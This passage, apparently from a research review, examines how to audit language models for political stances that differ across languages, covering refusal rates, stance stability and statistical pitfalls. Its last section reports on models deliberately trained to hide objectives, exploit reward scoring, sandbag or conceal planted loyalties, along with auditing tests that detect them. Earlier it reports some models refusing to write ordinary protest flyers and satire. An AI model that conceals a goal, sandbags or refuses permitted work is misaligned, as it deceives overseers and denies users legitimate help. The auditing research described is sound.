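When the Board asked for a protest flyer or a satirical limerick, the models refused, on average, 14 percent of requests about the permissive countries and 34 percent of those about the restrictive ones. Refusal rates varied widely between models. xAI's Grok 4 Fast and Google's Gemini 3 Flash never refused. Meta's Llama 4 Maverick went from 0 percent for the permissive countries to 30 percent for the restrictive ones, and DeepSeek's R1 went from 4 to 30 percent. Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 had a larger gap, from 16 to 59 percent.

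On this measure an American model and a Chinese one look almost the same. R1's refusals can't all have been about China. China accounts for a fifth of the requests about restrictive countries, so even if R1 refused all of those, it must also have refused about 12 percent of the requests about the other four countries to reach 30 percent for the group. That is three times its rate for the permissive countries. Some of a Chinese model's apparent protection of Beijing is therefore probably a wider tendency not to criticise governments that punish their critics.

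The Board also asked yes-or-no questions, such as whether the user should support a government or join a protest against it. The models declined these equally often for both groups of countries, 41 percent of the time. When R1 did answer, it sided with the authorities in 84 percent of its answers about China and 2 percent of those about Turkey. DeepSeek's V3 sided with them in all 60 of its answers about China, and Claude Sonnet 4 did so in 3 percent. DeepSeek's models therefore refuse questions about several authoritarian countries but are much more selective about which governments they support.

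Concern for the user's safety could explain part of the refusal gap. Most models refused to write flyers, which someone might carry at a protest, more often than limericks. When models advised against protesting in a restrictive country, 57 percent of their explanations mentioned risk, compared with 12 percent for permissive countries. But such explanations are poor evidence of why a model refuses. Claude Sonnet 4 refused all five requests for a flyer against Xi Jinping, at times saying that it did not make such material about any political leader, but it made all five flyers requested against Donald Trump and all five against King Charles.

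Claude Sonnet 4 refused 47.5 percent of the requests for critical material about Taiwan, compared with 7.5 percent for the other four permissive places. Neither the safety explanation nor one based on local law accounts for this difference, because criticising Taiwan's president is legal and safe. The model may have learned to treat Taiwan as a delicate subject whatever the request, either from text that treats it that way or from training that aimed at neutrality.

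The Oversight Board says it cannot determine the cause of the refusals. Its ten countries differ in many ways besides their speech laws, and it did not include an invented country for comparison. Combining the two designs would be more informative. Researchers could set the petition in an invented country and add one sentence saying its government jails organisers. A model that refuses because of the risk to the user should refuse there as well as in China, while a model trained only to protect Beijing should help with the invented country's petition.

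### Rewording the question and arguing back

The remaining studies changed the wording, the role the model plays or the politician named, and looked for stances that did not change. *Measuring Political Stance and Consistency in Large Language Models* asked nine models about 24 disputed issues. It asked each question directly in three paraphrases and took the majority answer as the model's stance. It then tried to change that stance in four ways: adding a short argument for the other side, adding arguments for both sides, reversing the question (asking whether Russia was *unjustified* instead of justified), and translating the question into the languages of the countries involved.

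Of the 216 stances, 118 stayed the same in every test. Grok-3-mini changed its stance on only five issues and the French model Mistral 7B on 19. In the seven models that could handle translation, it changed 30 stances, more than any other test, while an opposing argument changed 27. The comparison is rough, since translation applied to only 18 of the issues, and for disputes between countries with different languages a change in either language counted. In 36.7 percent of the cases involving those disputes, the model reversed its stance between the two languages. For example, GPT-4o-mini sided with Greece over the Aegean islands when asked in Greek and with Turkey when asked in Turkish.

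A model that changes its answer after reading a good argument is doing what we would want from a person, so not every change is a sign of weakness. But the arguments added here were at most a line long. Each stance was also based on three answers sampled with a good deal of randomness, so chance will account for some of the reversals.

Two stances never changed in any model. All nine said that Palestinians are oppressed and that four Arab states were wrong to blockade Qatar in 2017. The models came from American, French and Chinese companies, which seem unlikely to share a mandate about Qatar.

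DeepSeek is the obvious candidate for an imposed stance, since its developer had the clearest motive to train one. It was the only model whose answers supported Beijing on the treatment of minorities, on Xinjiang and on the South China Sea. The paper says DeepSeek never departed from its pro-government positions. The results support this for Tibet, the South China Sea and the artificial islands there, but they show two changes on Xinjiang, the most sensitive of these issues, where DeepSeek was the least stable of the nine models. Seven models from OpenAI, Google, xAI and Meta answered that China was violating human rights in Xinjiang, and none of them changed its stance under any method.

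### Political personas

Instructing a model to play a role is a stronger intervention than rewording the prompt. *Navigating the digital spectrum* gave the 62 statements of the Political Compass to eight models from Google's Gemma 3 and Alibaba's Qwen 3 families, both without a role and with instructions to answer as a centrist or a supporter of one of four ideologies. It sampled 300 combinations of language, wording and answer format for each model and role.

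Assigning a role changed the larger models' scores a lot. On an economic scale from −10 (left) to +10 (right), the Gemma model with 12 billion parameters scored −2.73 without a role, +6.94 as a believer in free markets and −7.42 as a Marxist. Changing the language shifted scores by well under one point. Since a one-sentence instruction can move the model's default position by nearly ten points, that default does little to limit what users can get from the model, though it still matters to the many users who never assign a role.

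The authoritarian left-winger was the one role the models adopted only in part. Excluding the smallest model, about 74 percent of their economic answers went in the requested direction, but only 48 percent of their social answers did, where answering without regard to content would give 50 percent. The models hardly ever refused to answer, which is some evidence against the idea that safety training blocked authoritarian answers. Their written explanations suggest that, in at least a few cases, they gave answers that fit the role but were scored as contrary to it. For example, the largest Gemma model, playing an authoritarian socialist, rejected a statement about racial superiority by appealing to equality and class solidarity. Plenty of real authoritarian socialists would have done the same, but the questionnaire counts that answer as libertarian. By its own account, the study cannot separate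 the effects of training text, safety training and the questionnaire's scoring.

The smallest Gemma model was the most stable. Its answers stayed at the 50 percent expected by chance on both scales, whichever role it was given, because it was not responding to the content of the statements. An auditor who looked only at its position near the centre of the compass might have concluded that it held firmly moderate views.

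### Swapping the politician's name

Asking a model for its opinion can make its answer more cautious. Elbouanani, Dufraisse and Popescu (2025), in *Analyzing Political Bias in LLMs via Target-Oriented Sentiment Classification*, gave seven models a routine task instead. They took 450 sentences from European news and replaced the politician's name in each with those of 1,319 real politicians in turn. The models classified each sentence as positive, negative or neutral about the person named, in English, French, Spanish, Russian, Arabic and Chinese. This produced nearly 25 million answers.

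The right answer depends on the sentence and not on the name, so a fair model should give the same label every time. For each sentence, Elbouanani and colleagues measured the departure from this with entropy:

*H* = −Σ *p* log *p*

where *p* is the share of names that received a given label and the sum runs over the three labels. If all the names get "positive", *H* is zero. If 80 percent get "positive" and 20 percent "neutral", *H* is 0.72 bits. The average over all sentences is the model's inconsistency in that language, and it was above zero in all 42 combinations of model and language.

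Entropy doesn't measure which parties the models favour, so the researchers also compared average labels by party. The models generally rated the same sentences as more favourable when they named left or centre politicians, and less favourable when they named far-right politicians. The effect was strongest in English, French and Spanish. It was also stronger, and more similar across languages, in larger models. In Arabic, the larger of two Llama models showed a clear bias against the far right, but the smaller one did not.

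To check that politics was responsible for the bias, Elbouanani and colleagues replaced each politician with an invented person of the same sex, age and country. Most of the bias disappeared, leaving only a slight bias toward women's names and against Russian and other non-Western names. The original bias therefore came mainly from what the models had learned about particular politicians.

The researchers suggest that training text is the cause, and I find that plausible. News coverage of far-right politicians is often hostile, and the same tilt appears in models from several countries, including Alibaba's. It would be odd for a developer to train a model to misjudge sentences about Marine Le Pen. But all seven models had been through post-training, and the study did not test their base versions, so it can't rule out that similar post-training produced the tilt.

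One of the seven, Aya Expanse, shows how a data prior can stop differing between languages. Its developers relied heavily on text translated from English and other well-supported languages, and it showed a stronger bias in Arabic, Russian and Chinese than the other models did. Translation had apparently spread a stance common in English text without anyone choosing it.

### Whether stability points to imposition

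A stance that survives every wording and every role is arguably better evidence of imposition than a language gap is. A developer under a mandate has to expect users to rephrase their questions, so it would train and test the model on many versions of each. A view that the model picked up incidentally should change more easily. *Measuring Political Stance* cites research by Lunardi and colleagues arguing that consistent answers across paraphrases may reveal a genuine leaning, and inconsistent ones a lack of understanding. The Oversight Board likewise suspects that training text produces relatively weak associations and that the more consistent behaviour comes from post-training.

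A genuine leaning is not necessarily imposed. If nearly all of a model's training text agrees on a point, the model will give the same answer however the question is phrased, as it does when asked for the capital of France. The stance on Qatar seems to be an example, as does the tilt against far-right politicians, which turned up in six languages.

The wording study allows a rough estimate of how strongly stability suggests that a stance was imposed. About 55 percent of its stances stayed stable under every method. Suppose that nearly all of them were data priors, so that a data prior stays stable 55 percent of the time, and suppose, generously, that an imposed stance always does. The likelihood ratio is then 1/0.55, or about 1.8. After a great deal of testing, a stable result would raise an auditor's estimate of the probability of imposition only modestly, from 50 to 65 percent or from 10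 to 17 percent.

Even this may be too generous, because imposed stances are sometimes the fragile ones. A filter that looks for a leader's name fails when the user describes the leader instead. In Vo and colleagues' tests of Olmo, most of the preferences that post-training added were fragile. If that holds for politics, a stable stance would, if anything, be more likely to come from pretraining. DeepSeek changed its stance on Xinjiang twice, while seven critical models never changed theirs. This fits the same pattern, but a single issue is weak evidence.

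So stability has the same problem as the language gap. To interpret it, an auditor would need to know how often each cause produces it, and nobody has measured that for political stances. I think an auditor would learn more from a stance that holds under every wording and role, disappears when the request names another country, and is missing from other developers' models. A mandate to protect one government should produce this pattern, unlike a broad data prior such as the one about Qatar. DeepSeek's favourable opinions of China come close, at least on the last two conditions. But the pattern would not rule out training data shaped by a state, which is selective in the same way.

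## Errors that look like inconsistency

Before asking why a model's answers differ between languages, an auditor has to check that the audit did not produce the difference. Translation, scoring rules, discarded answers and chance can all make a model appear inconsistent even when its position is the same in every language.

### How much disagreement chance produces

Switzerland holds national votes several times a year, and the government publishes information on each proposal in German, French, Italian and Romansh, which has only about 60,000 regular speakers. *Progressive in Principle, Centrist in Practice*, published in June 2026, used the official texts for 48 votes held since 2021. It gave nine leading models a short summary of each proposal in each language and told them to answer only yes or no. Google's Gemini refused 98 percent of the German questions, which left eight models to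 compare.

GPT-5.4 gave the same answer in all four languages on 97.9 percent of the votes, DeepSeek on 81.2 percent and Mistral on 50.0 percent. But some disagreement is accidental, and comparing more languages produces more of it. The *noise floor* is the disagreement that appears when nothing relevant has changed.

To estimate it, suppose that a model has one stance on each question, the same in every language, and that each answer independently departs from that stance with probability *e*. The four answers agree if none of them departs or if all of them do:

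P(all four agree) = (1 − *e*)⁴ + *e*⁴

With *e* = 0.05, this comes to about 81 percent. An error in one answer out of 20 would therefore produce DeepSeek's figure, even if its stance were the same in every language. It would take errors in about 16 percent of answers to produce Mistral's figure. The third column of the table gives the error rate that would explain each model's result.

| Model | Same answer in every language | Error rate needed | Yes, German | Yes, French | Yes, Italian | Yes, Romansh |
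|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 97.9% | 0.5% | 48% | 48% | 46% | 46% |
| Claude | 93.8% | 1.6% | 50% | 46% | 50% | 48% |
| Qwen | 83.3% | 4.5% | 45% | 52% | 51% | 46% |
| Grok | 83.3% | 4.5% | 6% | 17% | 10% | 13% |
| DeepSeek | 81.2% | 5% | 54% | 60% | 56% | 58% |
| Command A | 77.1% | 6% | 50% | 50% | 40% | 54% |
| Llama | 58.3% | 13% | 65% | 54% | 94% | 58% |
| Mistral | 50.0% | 16% | 17% | 19% | 38% | 82% |

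Real errors are not independent, because they tend to cluster on questions where the model has no firm view. Suppose a model answers nine questions in ten without error and answers the tenth by a separate coin toss in each language. Its average error rate is still 5 percent, but its four languages now agree on about 91 percent of questions. If errors alone would leave agreement that high, DeepSeek's 81.2 percent would suggest a real difference between languages.

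Errors can also lean in one direction. Llama answered yes to 94 percent of the questions in Italian and 54 to 65 percent in the other three languages, whereas random errors would have left the four rates about equal. McNemar's test checks for this by taking only the questions on which two languages gave different answers and testing whether the changes go mostly one way.

Other kinds of dependence can hide a real difference between languages. The Swiss study left the title and date of each vote in German in all four versions, which may have made the answers more alike. A model that nearly always says no will also look consistent. If Grok's answers in the four languages were independent, they would still all agree about 61 percent of the time because it rarely said yes. For Qwen, which said yes about half the time, the figure is 12 percent. Both models scored 83.3 percent, but given these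 chance rates, that score is much better evidence of consistency in Qwen than in Grok.

An auditor can measure how often wording alone changes a model's answers by asking each question in four wordings in one language and counting how often all four answers agree. Agreement across four languages is informative only if it is clearly lower than agreement across the four wordings. The Swiss study did not test different wordings, but it varied how much of the official text it showed the models, and their answers stayed the same on 81 to 96 percent of the votes. For most of the models, then, changing the language seems to have mattered little more than lengthening the text.

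Repeating an identical question measures only the randomness in how a model picks its words. Lukauskas and Šarkauskaitė (2026), in *Plausible but Not Valid*, asked models to fill in a workplace survey as if they were particular Lithuanian employees. Switching between Lithuanian and English moved each answer by an average of 0.26 points on the response scale. An auditor can check whether a shift of that size is more than sampling noise by comparing it with the shift between two runs in the same language. Even if it is clearly larger, it could still come from the translation. Too few repetitions can also mislead. *People Are Not Just Their Countries*, a 2026 study of European values, asked each question 20 times, which leaves a margin of error of about 22 percentage points on any single question when a model splits evenly between two answers.

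### Refusals that disappear from the figures

The Swiss agreement rates leave out refusals. Mistral refused 42 percent of the Romansh questions, so on about 20 of the 48 votes the study compared only three languages, and three answers are more likely to all match than four. If all of Mistral's refusals were in Romansh, an error rate of about 18 percent, rather than 16, would be needed to produce its 50 percent agreement.

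Mistral's yes rate of 82 percent in Romansh is based on only about 28 answers. To see how much the refusals matter, an auditor can count them all as no, then all as yes, which gives a range of 48 to 90 percent. Even the low end is far above Mistral's 17 percent in German, so refusals may exaggerate the gap but cannot account for all of it.

Refusal rates also depend on how much text the auditor provides. Gemini refused 98 percent of the German questions when given only a summary and 13 percent when given the full text, while Grok refused more often when given more text. An auditor who used only one length of text could easily mistake this sensitivity for a policy about one language.

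### Translation and wording

A model may answer a translated question differently only because the translation differs slightly in meaning from the original. *Language Non-Invariance in the Ideological Evaluation of Large Language Models*, published in October 2026, examined how much of the difference in answers between languages this explains. The researchers gave the 62 statements of the Political Compass to GPT-3.5, GPT-4o, GPT-5.2, Qwen-2.5 and Mistral Large in English, Spanish and French, four times in each language.

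GPT-3.5 moved furthest between languages. On the economic scale, where lower numbers are further left, it scored −5.7 in English, −3.5 in Spanish and −0.9 in French. Other models moved less, and not all in the same direction. Ranking the models in Spanish or French instead of English reversed the order of four or five of the ten pairs. Some of these reversals mean little, since GPT-4o and Mistral were only 0.06 points apart on the social scale in English. But the clearest shifts between languages were all more than twice as large as their run-to-run variation.

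The researchers then used the translation program DeepL to make new Spanish and French versions. The new Spanish text differed from the official one in 55 of the 62 statements. Of the 13 shifts that had not depended on a few particular statements, 12 kept their direction and still did not depend on a few statements. The official translations were therefore not the main cause of the shifts.

Rewording the statements had a larger effect than the new translation. The researchers translated all three questionnaires into German and back, which changed the phrasing of most statements. GPT-3.5's economic shift between English and French fell from 4.8 points to 2.6, and its shift between English and Spanish fell from 2.1 points to zero. The Spanish shift had remained after the new translation, so an auditor who ran only that check would have reported a gap that depended on the wording.

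The rewording also moved four of the five models 0.9 to 2.5 points to the right in English, more than the average move of 0.8 points between English and Spanish in the original test. An error in the English version will show up as a gap with every other language, so the auditor needs several wordings in English too. *Measuring the Machine* (2026) used 6 to 20 versions of each survey question and found that answers sometimes changed with the capitalization of "God" or with British instead of American spelling.

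Someone who reads both languages well can also look for altered meanings directly, preferably before seeing any answers, since knowing the answers could tempt them to fault the questions with the largest gaps. The October researchers checked the statements before seeing the answers and flagged ten of the 62. Those ten accounted for 17 percent of the movement between English and Spanish on the economic scale and 22 percent on the social scale. Removing them did not reverse any of the clear shifts.

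### Questions and labels that belong to one country

Even a perfect translation can change which country a model assumes a statement is about. A model may take the Political Compass statement "The rich are too highly taxed" to be about Denmark when it reads it in Danish, and about Bulgaria when it reads it in Bulgarian. These are different claims, because Bulgaria's top tax rate is far lower. Naming the country in every version removes this ambiguity.

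Survey researchers have a stricter requirement, *measurement invariance*, which means that the same score must reflect the same attitude in every population. *People Are Not Just Their Countries* (2026) cites a warning by Alemán and Woods that value scores from the World Values Survey fail this requirement outside advanced post-industrial democracies. *GYROval* (2026), a benchmark of cultural values, notes that Welzel, who created an index based on that survey, considers strict invariance unnecessary. It also cites an analysis by Sokolov in which only the part of that index on reproductive choice was comparable across countries.

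Even without settling this dispute, an auditor can learn something by using a second questionnaire. When the October researchers used one, three models moved left on economic questions from English to Spanish, whereas only Mistral had on the Political Compass. GPT-3.5's move to the right disappeared. Models' answers differed between languages on both questionnaires, but which models moved, and in which direction, depended on the questionnaire.

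The Swiss study found a similar problem within one language. On a German questionnaire for voters, models agreed most with left-wing parties, but on the referendums, most models agreed more with centrist parties. The answer format may explain part of the difference, because the questionnaire offered four options and the referendums offered two.

Political labels are even harder to translate than questions. The October researchers also told the models to answer as a *peronista*, *kirchnerista*, *radical*, *macrista* or *libertario*, five Argentine political identities. In Argentina, a *radical* supports the centrist Radical Civic Union, while in English the word suggests an extremist. Qwen's position did not clearly shift between languages when it had no role. With a role, it shifted between English and Spanish for two of the five identities, and for four when the researchers included French.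 Mistral's position shifted clearly only when it had no role.

*Same Model, Different Politics?* (Levy Yeyati, Ciappa and Onofri, 2026), an earlier version of this work from April, averaged the results with and without personas. It found a gap between English and Spanish in Qwen but not in Mistral, the reverse of the October result without personas. An auditor who uses personas should therefore report the results without a persona separately, and describe each persona by its policies instead of a party name.

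### Forced choices and the meaning of "yes"

Röttger, Hofmann and colleagues (2024), in *Political Compass or Spinning Arrow?*, warned early on that forced-choice tests mislead. They found 12 studies that had given the Political Compass to language models, ten of which pressed the models to pick one of the test's four options, none of them neutral. In their own tests without that pressure, four of ten models never picked an option, and the model that picked one most often still failed to about a quarter of the time. In a sample of the replies that fitted no option, nearly all stressed that an AI cannot hold opinions, and 63 percent argued both sides. A forced choice would have recorded a stance for each of these replies.

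They also asked for the model's opinion in ten nearly identical ways, all in English. A Mistral model contradicted itself on 14 of the 62 statements and GPT-3.5 on 23. Applied to ten answers instead of four, the noise-floor formula gives error rates of about 2.5 percent for the Mistral model and 4.5 percent for GPT-3.5. At GPT-3.5's rate, the answers to four English wordings would all agree on about 83 percent of questions, barely more than DeepSeek's agreement across four languages. Newer models may be more consistent, but an error rate of 5 percent is plausible.

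Many researchers have since replaced questionnaires with tasks that people give to chatbots. *IssueBench* (2025) contains thousands of realistic requests for writing help on each issue, and Lim and Röttger used requests of this kind to compare Chinese and American models. The auditor then measures which side the finished text favors. A slanted letter or report is also closer to what would harm a user than a questionnaire answer is.

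Auditors still use forced choices, and recent evidence suggests that these can work if their order and wording are balanced. In *Same Judgment, Different Yes*, Huang, Lu and Cai (2026) collected 1.1 million replies from eight models about short moral stories in six languages. Some prompts asked for a free sentence and others for a choice between two lettered statements. The researchers presented the statements in both orders and asked each question in opposite wordings, such as whether an act was wrong and whether it was right. The two methods gave similar judgments across the stories, with a median correlation of 0.92. But about 15 percent of the free sentences took no clear side, compared with 1 percent of the lettered answers, so forcing a choice still hides indecision.

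Answers to negative questions can also be misread, because "yes" does not always mean the same thing across languages. Someone who disapproves of an act and hears "Do you not agree with it?" can answer either yes or no in English and mean the same thing. In Japanese, the usual word for yes confirms the negative, so it means "I do not agree." Huang and colleagues compared the first word of each reply with the full sentence. The two conflicted 3.3 percent of the time after ordinary questions and 31.3 percent of the time after negative ones.

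The conflicts also differed by language. When a question negated an adjective such as "wrong", the models' yes or no referred to the adjective in 97 percent of English replies but only 21 percent of Chinese ones. A program that scored only the first word would report a large difference between languages even when the judgments were identical. An auditor can avoid this by scoring the whole sentence or not asking negative questions.

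Even on ordinary questions, the models tended to answer no. On average, they judged an act wrong about 22 percentage points more often when asked whether it was right than when asked whether it was wrong. The strength of this bias depended on the combination of model and language, so it can look like a difference between languages if a questionnaire uses only one wording. Averaging over both wordings cancels the bias.

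The Swiss study asked about each proposal in only one direction. It attributes the frequent "no" votes of Grok and Mistral to dislike of change, because both models rejected progressive and conservative proposals at similar rates. A habit of answering "no" would produce the same pattern. To separate the two explanations, the researchers could phrase half the questions as "Should voters reject this proposal?"

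The order of the options matters as well. In each of the seven most consistent models that Labat and colleagues tested, language was more informative about the answer than order was, after a correction for the number of groups being compared. Without the correction, the two looked about equally informative, because there were 120 orders and only eight languages, and splitting answers into many small groups makes any variable look informative. An auditor should still use the same set of orders in every language.

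### Languages the model handles badly

A model that misunderstands some questions will appear to hold a weaker position than it does. Let *s* be the share of answers that would favour a government if the model understood every question, and *e* the share of questions on which a misunderstanding reverses the answer. The measured share is

*s*(1 − *e*) + (1 − *s*)*e*

If *s* is 0.90 and the model misreads 2 percent of the English questions, the auditor measures 88 percent in English. If it misreads 20 percent in a smaller language, the auditor measures 74 percent. The 14-point gap comes entirely from misreading, but it looks like a stance that weakens outside English.

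The auditor can estimate *e* by asking factual questions with known answers. These should use similar vocabulary to the political questions, and the correct answer should be yes for half of them, so that a model that tends to agree does not appear to know the answers. The auditor can then correct the measured share *m* with (*m* − *e*)/(1 − 2*e*), which turns the 74 percent back into 90. The correction assumes that the model misreads political questions as often as factual ones. If *e* is close to one half, the answers contain almost no information, and the auditor should drop that language. Weeber and colleagues used a cruder version of this idea when they excluded whole models that failed their consistency checks.

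Mistral's poor Romansh may explain some of its results. If its answers had instead reflected the opinions of each language's speakers, they should have differed most between German and French on the votes that divided German-speaking and French-speaking cantons. The Swiss study found no such pattern in any model, but its test had only about a 55 percent chance of detecting a modest correlation, so the missing pattern is weak evidence against that explanation. Llama had trouble with Italian, which has plenty of web text, so a shortage of text is not an obvious explanation for its results.

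### Judges that favour a language or a developer

Large audits usually use a judge model to classify free-text answers. The formula for misunderstood questions also applies to the judge's errors. If the judge misclassifies 5 percent of English replies and 15 percent of Korean ones, a model whose replies are 80 percent favourable in both languages will score 77 percent in English and 71 percent in Korean.

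One check is to translate all replies into a common language before scoring them, as Waight and colleagues did for their human raters in the *Nature* study. Translation may change the tone, so the auditor should also have native speakers score a sample of the originals in each language. The auditor should then measure the judge's agreement with the native speakers separately for each language, because an overall rate can hide poor agreement in languages other than English.

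Huang and colleagues used Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 5 as their judge, although three of the eight models they tested were Claude models, including Sonnet 5 itself. Two other judge models agreed with it on 95.5 and 97.2 percent of the replies they checked. Native readers agreed with it on 95.5 percent of 400 replies in Chinese, English, German and Japanese, but nobody checked the Korean and French replies by hand. Self-preference is a smaller risk here than in most audits, because the judge only had to identify what a reply asserted, not decide which of two replies was more favourable.

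To detect self-preference, an auditor can have judges from two developers score the same replies from both developers' models. Some judges give every model higher scores than other judges do. If each judge scores its own developer's models higher than this general difference explains, the excess is self-preference. The choice of judge can greatly change the results. For example, using a second judge roughly halved Yang and colleagues' main estimate for Chinese models.

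### Many comparisons at once

Comparing every pair of four languages in eight models takes 48 tests, six for each model. At the usual threshold of 5 percent, an auditor would expect two or three false alarms even if language had no effect on the models' answers. If the tests were independent, the chance of at least one false alarm would be about 91 percent.

The Swiss study used the Benjamini–Hochberg correction, which sorts the *p*-values from smallest to largest and compares the *k*-th with 0.05 × *k*/48. The last *p*-value below its limit counts as significant, as do all the smaller ones. After the correction, only Llama and Mistral still had significant differences. Llama had them in three language pairs, all involving Italian, and Mistral had them in four. DeepSeek had none, which fits the estimate that ordinary error could explain its disagreements.

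This method limits the expected share of an audit's reported results that are false. The Holm–Bonferroni method, which Lukauskas and Šarkauskaitė used, limits the chance of reporting even one false result. It compares the smallest *p*-value with 0.05/48, the next with 0.05/47 and so on, and stops at the first *p*-value above its threshold. An auditor who intends to accuse a particular developer should prefer this stricter method. Neither method helps if the auditor tries 20 languages and reports only the three with the largest gaps, so the auditor should list the planned comparisons before asking the first question.

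### What an audit should report

At a minimum, an audit that claims to have found a language gap should publish:

- the full text of every question in every language, with the source of each translation and the names of any personas
- the exact model version, the dates, the randomness setting and the number of answers to each question
- the agreement between different wordings within one language, next to the agreement between languages
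- separate results for each language, with the number of refusals, deflections and unreadable replies
- the results for each wording and order of options, or at least the size of any preference for yes, no or a position in the list
- the model's score on factual questions in each language
- the identity of the judge and its agreement with native speakers in each language
- the number of comparisons the auditor made, including those that found nothing

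If there is room to add only one number to the headline figure, it should be the agreement within a single language, because without it a reader cannot tell whether 81 percent is high or low. *Language Non-Invariance in the Ideological Evaluation of Large Language Models* comes close to this standard on wording and repetition, but it forced the models to choose, so it provides little evidence of how often they would have declined. The Swiss study reports refusals by language and corrects for its many tests, but it does not measure how much its models' answers vary between several wordings of the same German question.

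## Tests for a position that someone has hidden

A careful auditor can still miss a position that someone has deliberately hidden. The audit then finds nothing, just as it would for a model with no hidden position. To learn how often auditors miss hidden positions, researchers need models whose hidden positions they already know.

Researchers get models with a known hidden behaviour by training the behaviour in themselves. One team trains it into a model, and a second team tries to find it without being told what it is. The first team should also hand over some harmless models. The *hit rate* is the share of models with a planted behaviour that the second team flags, and the *false-alarm rate* is the share of harmless models it flags. Both are necessary, because a team that flagged every model would have a perfect hit rate.

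A planted answer can also reveal faults in the audit itself. *Lost in Translation* (2026) measures social bias in eight languages and sets its noise floor by rewording the English items. It describes faults in the measuring software that make every gap between languages look like noise. An auditor whose software had such a fault would clear every model, and might never notice without testing a model known to have a gap.

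### Hidden behaviours in 56 models

Marks and colleagues at Anthropic ran a well-known test of this kind in 2025. They trained a model to exploit flaws in the system that scores its answers and to conceal this objective, then asked four teams to investigate. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) reports that three teams found the objective. *Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits* (Lamerton and Roger, 2026) reports that asking the model directly never worked. One model and four teams are too few to estimate reliably how often such investigations succeed.

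Sheshadri and colleagues built a larger test with 56 models. They planted each of 14 behaviours in four models, each trained in a different way. The behaviours include a subtle preference for Russia's geopolitical interests in policy discussions and scepticism about laws regulating AI. They also trained the models not to confess. Instead of human teams, they used an agent running on Claude Haiku 4.5, a small Anthropic model, which investigated each model 16 times with each set of tools. The agent made ten guesses after each investigation, and the researchers counted a success if any guess was right.

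| What the agent could do | Investigations that found the behaviour |
|---|---|
| Chat with the model and write its system prompt | 35.5% |
| Also read summaries of automated test conversations | 30.9% |
| Also see replies after a push towards "honesty" inside the model | 22.3% |
| Also get batches of replies whose opening words another model had written | 51.6% |
| Also get batches of user messages written by the audited model | 53.2% |
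| Also get batches of plain text continued by the audited model | 58.0% |

The last three tools need no access to the weights, although a public chat page doesn't normally offer them. In each case a second model wrote 20 or 100 varied prompts and returned all the results together. When the agent had to write these prompts itself, it did no better than with chat alone, partly because it often didn't use the tool.

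Extra information sometimes hindered the agent. The "honesty" push made models admit to faults they did not have, and the agent wasted time investigating them. The agent's success rate also depended heavily on how the researchers had trained the model. Averaged across tools, it was 51.3 percent for the easiest group of models and 22.2 percent for the hardest. An auditor of a commercial product would not know which group the product resembled.

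One planted behaviour resembles a stance confined to one language. The model gives only positive feedback to people who say they work at Anthropic and treats everyone else normally. The agent rarely discovered this by chatting, because it had no reason to claim to work there. When the agent let the model write the user's messages, the invented users mentioned Anthropic, and the agent found the behaviour in 15 of 16 investigations of one version of the model and 14 of 16 of another. A model trained on Chinese examples might similarly invent users who write in Chinese, which would help the auditor choose which language to test, but this is a guess.

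These rates may overstate how well the tools work. Sheshadri and colleagues point out that narrow training of this kind changes a small part of a model, so the tendencies they planted may be easier to find than one that developed throughout training.

### Harmless models as decoys

AuditBench has no harmless models, so it can't be used to measure a false-alarm rate. The agent names ten behaviours every time and cannot report that a model is harmless.

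In *Auditing Games for Sandbagging*, Taylor, Black and colleagues (2025), mostly from Britain's AI Security Institute, ran an experiment with decoys to see whether auditors could detect sandbagging, which means doing worse on a test than one can. One team prepared two sandbagging models and three harmless ones, and could give any of them odd habits, such as switching languages or overusing double negatives, as long as these did not affect the model's test scores.

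After 160 hours of work, the auditors had classified one of the five models correctly. They caught one sandbagger, missed the other and flagged all three harmless models. With another 80 hours and permission to train the models, they got two right. Random guessing would get 2.5 right on average.

Five models are too few to estimate a rate, as Taylor and colleagues acknowledge, and poor test performance is different from a political stance. But the reason for the false alarms still matters for language audits. Harmless habits made the decoys look suspicious, and an auditor comparing languages would notice a model that switches languages for no reason.

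Repeating an investigation until something turns up creates false alarms for the same reason that making many comparisons between languages does. *Distill to Detect* (2026) therefore counts how many separate investigations recover the same preference, rather than flagging a model because one investigation reports a bias. Its own tool found a planted preference for owls in 28 of 30 investigations of a small Llama model, even after the researchers had trained the model further on mathematics.

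### No planted test compares languages

A search of papers published since June 2025 found no test in which one team planted a political stance and another tried to find it by comparing a model's answers across languages. None of the AuditBench tools makes this comparison. *Unknown Unknowns* (Srivastav, Pape and Schönherr, 2026), a study of how well language models detect manipulation, leaves other languages to future work. The method reviewed in this report therefore has no measured hit rate or false-alarm rate for hidden stances.

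A useful test would need four groups of models built from the same base:

- models with no special training
- models trained on state-scripted news, whose stance nobody chose
- models with a stance imposed in one language
- models with the same stance imposed in every language

The auditor would have to pick out the third and fourth groups. An auditor who looked only for gaps between languages would probably flag the second and third, and would miss the fourth. The same test would have missed the even shift across languages that Weeber and colleagues produced with English-only training. If the groups were equal in size, the auditor would catch half of the imposed stances and wrongly flag half of the other models, so a flag would be no evidence of imposition.

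That is a prediction, and a real auditor would use more than the gap. But it shows why the decoys must include models with a data prior. If every decoy were neutral, the same auditor would raise no false alarms and seem much more reliable.

The test would also have to be fairly large. If an auditor found 12 of 20 imposed stances, the measured hit rate would be 60 percent, but the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 39 to 78 percent. Sheshadri and colleagues have released their models, so an easy first step would be to question the ones loyal to Russia in Russian, English and Chinese, and do the same with the original Llama model.

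### Why most flagged models would be clean

If tampering is rare, most of the models that even a fairly good audit flags will not have been tampered with. Suppose, with invented figures, that someone has secretly tampered with 1 model in 200, and that an audit catches 60 percent of these and wrongly flags 20 percent of the rest. Among 2,000 models, the audit flags 6 of the 10 tampered models and 398 of the other 1,990. Only 6 of the 404 flagged models, or about 1.5 percent, have been tampered with.

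In general, if *h* is the hit rate, *f* the false-alarm rate and π the share of models with a hidden change, then

share of flagged models with a hidden change = *h*π / [*h*π + *f*(1 − π)]

The flag is still evidence, with a likelihood ratio of *h*/*f*, or 3 here, but the odds started at 1 to 199. For a flag to raise them to even, an audit with the same hit rate would need a false-alarm rate of about 0.3 percent. To be reasonably sure of a rate that low, researchers would have to test roughly 1,000 harmless models without a false alarm, and Taylor and colleagues' main game had three harmless models.

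Passing the audit is not very reassuring either. Of the 1,596 models that pass, 4 have a hidden change, so a pass lowers the probability of a hidden change only from 0.5 to 0.25 percent.

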